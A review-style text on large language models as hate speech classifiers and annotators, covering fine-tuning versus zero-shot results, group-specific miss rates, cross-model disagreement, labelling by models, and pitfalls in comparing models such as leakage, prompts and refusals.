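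The cost of human review depends on how well the classifier detects hate, because the classifier determines how many tweets people must read. At the baseline settings, reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets in all eight languages would have cost a sixth of Twitter's revenue. Arabic and Turkish drive up that total because the ranking is worst in those languages, and a better classifier would reduce it. The audit gives good reason to think that Twitter could have done much more about widely shared hate in English, French and German with the tools available.

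## Large language models as hate speech classifiers and annotators

A large language model can classify posts from a written instruction, without a labelled training set, and researchers can put their definition of hate speech directly into that instruction. This only partly solves two of the main problems with older classifiers. GPT-5.1, for example, flagged far too many permitted tweets in the Twitter audit. Fine-tuned language models usually beat BERT-type models, but models that work from an instruction alone still confuse offensive language with hate, and some miss more hate against women than against other groups.

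### Zero-shot use, fine-tuning and labelling

In zero-shot classification, researchers typically ask the model to answer 1 if a post is hateful and 0 if it isn't. In few-shot classification, the prompt also includes a few labelled examples. Neither method changes the model.

Fine-tuning changes the model and requires the same kind of labelled posts that BERT needs. Adjusting billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

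Researchers can also use a language model as an annotator, taking its answers as labels to train or test another classifier, usually a smaller one that costs less to run on millions of posts. Any consistent mistake in the labels then carries over into that classifier or distorts its test score.

### Gains from fine-tuning

Singh, Bhattacharjee and Chakraborty (2025), in *Rethinking Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, report some of the clearest gains. They fine-tuned four open language models and two multilingual BERT-type models on three datasets. One of these, IndoHateMix, was new. It contains 11,725 posts from the Indian social network Koo, many of which mix Hindi and English or write one language in the other's script. The table shows accuracy for the best language model and its competitors:

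| Model | HateXplain | Implicit Hate Corpus | IndoHateMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| mBERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Perspective API | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

(The paper also reports F1, but at least one value must be a mistake. XLM-RoBERTa's F1 of 0.33 on IndoHateMix is lower than the macro F1 of 0.38 for calling every post non-hateful.)

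The IndoHateMix test set has about 2,300 posts, so Llama's ten-point lead over mBERT is far too large to be sampling error. Even when fine-tuned on a random tenth of the training posts, Llama scored higher, on average over five runs, than mBERT trained on all of them.

The baselines make the gains look somewhat larger than they are. mBERT is multilingual, which is a handicap on the two English datasets. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, Muhamad and Sari's English BERT had a macro F1 of 0.777, not far below Llama's 0.81, although the two studies split the data differently. Singh and colleagues also left the offensive posts out of HateXplain, which removed the hardest distinction. For Perspective API, they took the highest of six scores, including profanity, and used an untuned threshold of 0.5.

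Unlike the other models, GPT-4o-mini was not trained on the datasets' labels, so comparing it with them does not test which language model is better. The IndoHateMix annotators, for example, labelled a post hateful that criticises party leaders for embracing "a stupid friend" and mentions no protected group. A fine-tuned model can learn from the labels that these annotators count political insults as hate. GPT-4o-mini received no definition of hate speech, so it had no information about how these annotators applied the term.

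*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) compares fine-tuned and zero-shot versions more fairly by using the same 4-billion-parameter model and instructions for both. The fine-tuned version clearly beat the zero-shot one. A version not trained on the dataset used for testing also generally did better than zero-shot, so the gain can't come only from learning one dataset's labelling habits.

However, neither size nor fine-tuning guarantees better performance. In Nge and colleagues' 2026 comparison, gpt-oss-20b and RoBERTa had the same macro F1 on tweets from extremist groups before rebalancing. In *ParsHate* (2026), a study of Persian hate speech, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 both had an F1 of 84 out of 100 on explicit hate, but only 3 and 6, respectively, on implicit hate.

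### Swearing, implied hate and slang

*Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reported that Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 were too sensitive when detecting implicit hate. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found a similar tendency in three newer models, GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B. Using HateXplain's three classes (normal, offensive and hateful), each model on average gave posts a more serious label than the annotators had.

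Much of the difficulty lies in telling offensive posts from hateful ones. In *To Jev or Not?*, the best commercial language model, Sol, labelled 42% of HateXplain's 548 offensive posts as hate speech and 14% as normal. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested models on hate without swear words and on harmless swearing. The models did consistently worse on both, which suggests that they rely on profanity as a sign of hate, as older classifiers did.

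GPT-5 has a related problem in *ParsHate*, where it flagged harmless metaphors. Implicit hate made up 22% of the hateful posts it missed, compared with 31% for the fine-tuned Llama 3. These percentages don't show how much implicit hate either model found, since they also depend on how much explicit hate each one missed.

Some apparent model errors may be faults in the gold labels. In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) score a model's explanation separately from its answer, checking, for example, whether it quotes words that affect the prediction and names the group under attack. They describe a HateXplain post for which the model's answer counts as wrong even though its explanation is coherent, and suggest that human moderators might agree with the model's answer.

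*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts chose the protected groups using each country's laws, so the groups differ between languages. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates for each language, and native speakers corrected them. Three native speakers then checked each of 16,415 test sentences. The researchers kept 13,579 for which all three agreed with the intended label and found no fault, so the test leaves out the most debatable cases.

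The models did worst on slang and also struggled with implicit hate and counter speech. The hardest language was Tagalog according to the abstract, but Vietnamese according to the introduction. Another 19,802 sentences come directly from a language model, and native speakers checked only 400 of them, so results on those sentences are less reliable.

### The same sentence about different groups

In one of the most recent tests, reported in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on 24 and 25 September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful texts, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Röttger and colleagues' BERT models had an ordinary accuracy of 60% to 63%. Wang and Song chose models suited to labelling large collections, so their results don't show how well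 the strongest models of late 2026 can perform.

They then looked at 325 hateful templates that HateCheck fills in identically for seven groups. For each group, they compared the share of missed sentences with the average for the other six:

Excess miss rate = group's miss rate − average miss rate for the other six groups

All three models missed more of the sentences about women than of those about other groups, by 8.3 percentage points with Hy4, 4.4 with DeepSeek and 1.6 with GLM. Hy4 missed about 9% of the sentences about women and 1% of the others. The sentences are identical except for the group they mention, so other differences in wording can't explain the gap. One of the early BERT models had a much larger gap on HateCheck, so this weakness has shrunk but remains.

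The models also had to give a reason for each answer. Hy4 missed a sentence about women in 30 of the templates. One of these sentences was "I really can't stand women like you". In 22 of the 30 templates, Hy4 described the sentence as personal dislike or denied that it attacked a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. A model's stated reason may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the pattern suggests that Hy4 applies a different standard to women.

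A majority vote among models would not fix all such errors, because all four models were wrong about the same text 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models tended to classify as hate speech but HateCheck does not.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

An explicit definition does not always reduce mismatches of this kind. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, the gap for women remained, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. One model also began to miss more hate against immigrants, a group the definition does not mention.

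The general definition in *To Jev or Not?* helped on some datasets and hurt on others. It lowered the scores of five of the seven models on the dynamic dataset but raised Qwen3.5-2B's macro F1 by 23.6 points on HateXplain. The exact wording mattered less in the three-class test on HateXplain, where replacing the general definition with one based on Davidson et al. changed macro F1 by about two points at most.

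A definition of hate speech can lower a model's score without making the model worse, because it may move the model away from the rules that the dataset's annotators followed. Researchers who want to compare models therefore need to give all of them the definition behind the test labels and report results with and without it.

### How far models disagree

Without a shared definition of hate speech, the choice of model can determine whether a sentence is classified as hateful. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and an optional call to action. They scored each sentence with seven systems available in late 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

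The models' scores differed most for groups defined by education, class or interests, and less for groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation. Sentences attacking "woke people" received an average score of 0.943 from Mistral's service and 0.417 from OpenAI's moderation service. Many of the groups with inconsistent scores are not protected under most definitions of hate speech, and the researchers deliberately gave the models no definition. Much of the variation may therefore reflect differences in what counts as hate speech.

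Comparing raw scores also overstates how often the systems would make different decisions, because their scales aren't comparable. OpenAI's service flagged texts scoring above about 0.40, and Mistral's flagged those above about 0.63. For the general language models, the score at which the answer switched to "hate speech" differed from group to group.

The systems disagreed more clearly on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service between 0.018 and 0.142, so they would reach opposite decisions at almost any threshold. But the study has no human labels for these sentences, so it can't show which system was right. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the scores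 with people's judgements.

### Safety training and political personas

Developers train most commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and this might also affect how the models judge hateful text. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that censored models had a "strict accuracy" of 69.0% on implicit and explicit hate speech, compared with 64.1% for "uncensored" models, which have little safety training. This contradicts the theory, held by some users who prefer uncensored models, that those models judge more objectively.

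The size of that lead is uncertain. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 preprint reported 78.7% for the censored models and the same 64.1% for the others, a gap of 14.6 points that shrank to 4.9 in the published version. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of safety training, because deployed models can differ in other ways, such as size and original training data. Selvaganapathy and Nasim acknowledge this in the published version and attribute the results to censorship "as deployed". A cleaner test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

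Selvaganapathy and Nasim also told the models to answer as people with particular political views. The uncensored models' answers shifted readily with the persona, while the censored models' answers changed less. That stability is useful to a platform that needs consistent decisions, but less so to a researcher who wants to simulate how different people would react. Both types of model handled irony badly and did better for some targeted groups than for others. They were also overconfident, so a moderator can't use a model's stated certainty to decide which posts need human review.

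*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that, with Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing and right-wing personas were each better than the other at detecting hate against groups on their own side. According to the University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers used 400 personas with relatively extreme views, the personas changed precision and recall but not overall accuracy, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the effect.

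Demographic personas have been less useful as substitutes for annotators from different groups. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-Medium each gave much the same labels across personas of different ages (alphas of 0.86 and 0.87). In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), adding to the prompt whether the annotator was LGBTQ raised a Qwen model's agreement with human toxicity labels from a kappa of 0.157 to 0.246, which is still low.

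### Language models as annotators

Piot and colleagues compared three small language models with human annotators on HateXplain, the Berkeley corpus and DETESTS, a Spanish dataset. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all compressed to save memory. The average kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 across the datasets. Nemo's kappa with the human majority was 0.30 to 0.34, and the other two models were below 0.05. On HateXplain, Nemo flagged about half of the posts that the annotators had not called hateful. Some of these had probably been labelled offensive, which the researchers counted as non-hateful.

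The researchers then tested whether such labels could still show which of several classifiers is best. They created artificial classifiers by flipping a random share of the human labels, so a classifier with more flipped labels was worse. They ranked these by F1, first against the human labels and then against each language model's. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Nemo's tau was about 0.95 or higher on all three datasets, but DeepSeek's was −0.75 on the Berkeley corpus.

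The design explains both results. If a model's labels agree with people's labels clearly more often than chance would produce, each flipped label will on average lower a classifier's measured performance, even if agreement is poor. If the model's labels are unrelated to people's, the ranking can reverse. About 26% of the Berkeley comments are hateful, so flipping a random fifth of the labels raises the flagged share to 35%. The perfect classifier would have an F1 of 0.34 against labels assigned by coin toss, and the damaged one would have 0.41, because F1 rises with the share of comments flagged when half of the labels are "hateful".

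Real classifiers don't make random errors, and an evaluator that makes the same mistake as a classifier counts it as correct, which is also the problem with Perspective API. Piot and colleagues therefore haven't shown that language models can rank real classifiers that make similar errors, and they sensibly recommend checking the ranking against human labels on the target dataset first.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on Bangla hate speech and found their judgements biased and unstable. Larger models weren't reliably better. A model can hardly be expected to agree with people more than they agree with each other, so to estimate how much agreement was realistic, the researchers also had 55 people from different cultural backgrounds label 100 samples involving identity.

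Asking models about components of hate speech may work better than asking for one label. In *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) asked small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 the ten questions from the Berkeley corpus. The models' answers correlated strongly with people's on insult, humiliation and whether a comment attacked or defended a group, but correlated inversely on respect, sentiment and the direct question about hate speech. Demographic personas lowered the models' confidence without improving agreement.

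Inverted answers can still be useful, because a regression can give them a negative weight. Jradi and colleagues combined the models' answers this way and explained up to 71% of the variation in the corpus's hate speech scores (R² = 0.71). That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, the same as Kennedy and colleagues reported for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The regression learned its weights from human scores, so the method still needs human annotation.

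Labels from a language model can be good enough to train a smaller classifier, but the choice of labeller matters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four classifiers to detect anti-immigrant content on TikTok. When training texts were chosen at random, labels from one GPT set-up gave all four classifiers average learning-curve scores 3 to 4 points higher than labels from one Qwen set-up. Selecting the most uncertain texts for labelling instead changed the GPT results by −0.2 to 1.4 points.

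### Hate speech written by language models

Language models can also write hate speech, but most detectors were trained on posts written by people. HateBench (Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those detectors work on machine-written text. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and mostly reproduced the results. TweetHate, a model fine-tuned on tweets, had the highest F1 score in the repeat test, at 0.844 (0.864 in the original study). OpenAI's omni-moderation scored 0.838.

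Scores varied greatly with the model that wrote the text. The first two columns of this table are calculated from the number of hateful and non-hateful texts in HateBench:

| Source of the text | Hateful share | F1 from flagging everything | omni-moderation F1 | TweetHate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
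| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that detectors do worse on newer models' texts, but much of the pattern follows the share of texts that are hateful. If a detector had a precision and recall of 0.94 on GPT-3.5's texts, its F1 would fall to about 0.82 on a set where only 30% of the texts were hateful, even with the same recall and false positive rate. Omni-moderation's actual F1 on GPT-4's texts was 0.66, so these texts are probably harder to classify, but by less than the raw scores suggest. GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful texts in the new experiment, so this comparison can't be made for it.

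The detectors did worse on human-written comments from the Berkeley corpus, with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.66. Hateful comments are a minority there too, so part of this gap also comes from that imbalance rather than from the difference between human and machine writing.

Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini instead of people to label the newly generated texts. On the original texts, its F1 against the human labels was 0.865, and most of the disagreements were over texts that people had labelled non-hateful. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but only 0.76 for texts about Black people. When GPT-5-mini's labels were used as the standard, omni-moderation scored highest on every measure. The researchers suspect that this is because OpenAI made both systems. The new texts could also have suited omni-moderation better, but the result is a good reason not to use one company's model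 to evaluate another of its products.

### New problems in comparing models

Test sets such as HateCheck and HateXplain have been online for years with their labels, and may have been in the models' training data. Researchers can't easily check for such data leakage, because most developers don't publish their training data. Accuracy above 95% on HateCheck is therefore weaker evidence of ability than the same accuracy on new sentences would be. The gap for women is harder to attribute to leakage, since a model that had memorised the labels should have done well on every group.

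Testing on new data is the most direct way to stop memorised labels from inflating a model's scores. Singh and colleagues published IndoHateMix after the release of Llama 3.1, so the model can't have learned the dataset's labels during pretraining. Llama's lead over mBERT was larger on IndoHateMix than on the two older datasets, which suggests that memorised labels weren't the main reason for its success. *Which definition of hate speech* (2026), a student project at Delft University of Technology, added newly written cases as a control when testing Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

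Prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the settings of a fine-tuned model. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), GPT-3.5 had an average F1 of 0.67 on Roman Urdu hate speech with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 0.86 with a few (few-shot). A new classifier scoring 0.80 would beat the zero-shot baseline but not the few-shot one. Reporting the best batch instead of the average would also raise the zero-shot score to 0.83. Examples don't always help, though. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, every few-shot prompt did worse than the zero-shot one.

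The Danish study *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that language models without fine-tuning could beat fine-tuned BERT, but only with a suitable prompt. For a fair comparison, researchers should try the same number of prompts on every model and use development posts to choose the best prompt for each. They should also check how old the models are. *PersonaHate* (November 2026), for example, uses both GPT-4o-mini and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 as baselines, and beating GPT-4o-mini is a far smaller achievement.

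Large language models sometimes refuse to classify a post, a problem that BERT classifiers don't have. In Fasching and Lelkes' study, Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its averages leave out some of the most offensive material. Such omissions can change results substantially. In a hypothetical test with 200 hateful posts and 800 others, a model flags 120 of the hateful posts, misses 30 and refuses to answer on 50. It also flags 40 of the other posts and refuses on 10.

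| Treatment of refusals | F1, hateful class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Count them as "not hateful" | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Count them as "hateful" | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Count them all as wrong | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The model's answers are the same in every row, but F1 varies by 16 points. Piot and colleagues avoided refusals by allowing their models to output only "True" or "False". This simplifies scoring, but a user of the ordinary model would still encounter the refusals.

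Companies can change or withdraw a hosted model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective API. When Becker and colleagues repeated HateBench's prompts, GPT-3.5 produced 455 hateful texts, down from 1,079, and GPT-4 produced none, down from 312. Different labelling can't easily explain these drops, because all four downloaded models produced more hateful texts than before under the same new labels. Devashish Gosain and colleagues (2026) found that refusals and evasive replies to sensitive questions also varied with the user's location and language, and between hosted and local copies of the same model.

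A downloaded copy of a model avoids these changes. Researchers using hosted models can at least follow Wang and Song, who ran every request within two days, published the dates and the provider, and set the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) to zero.
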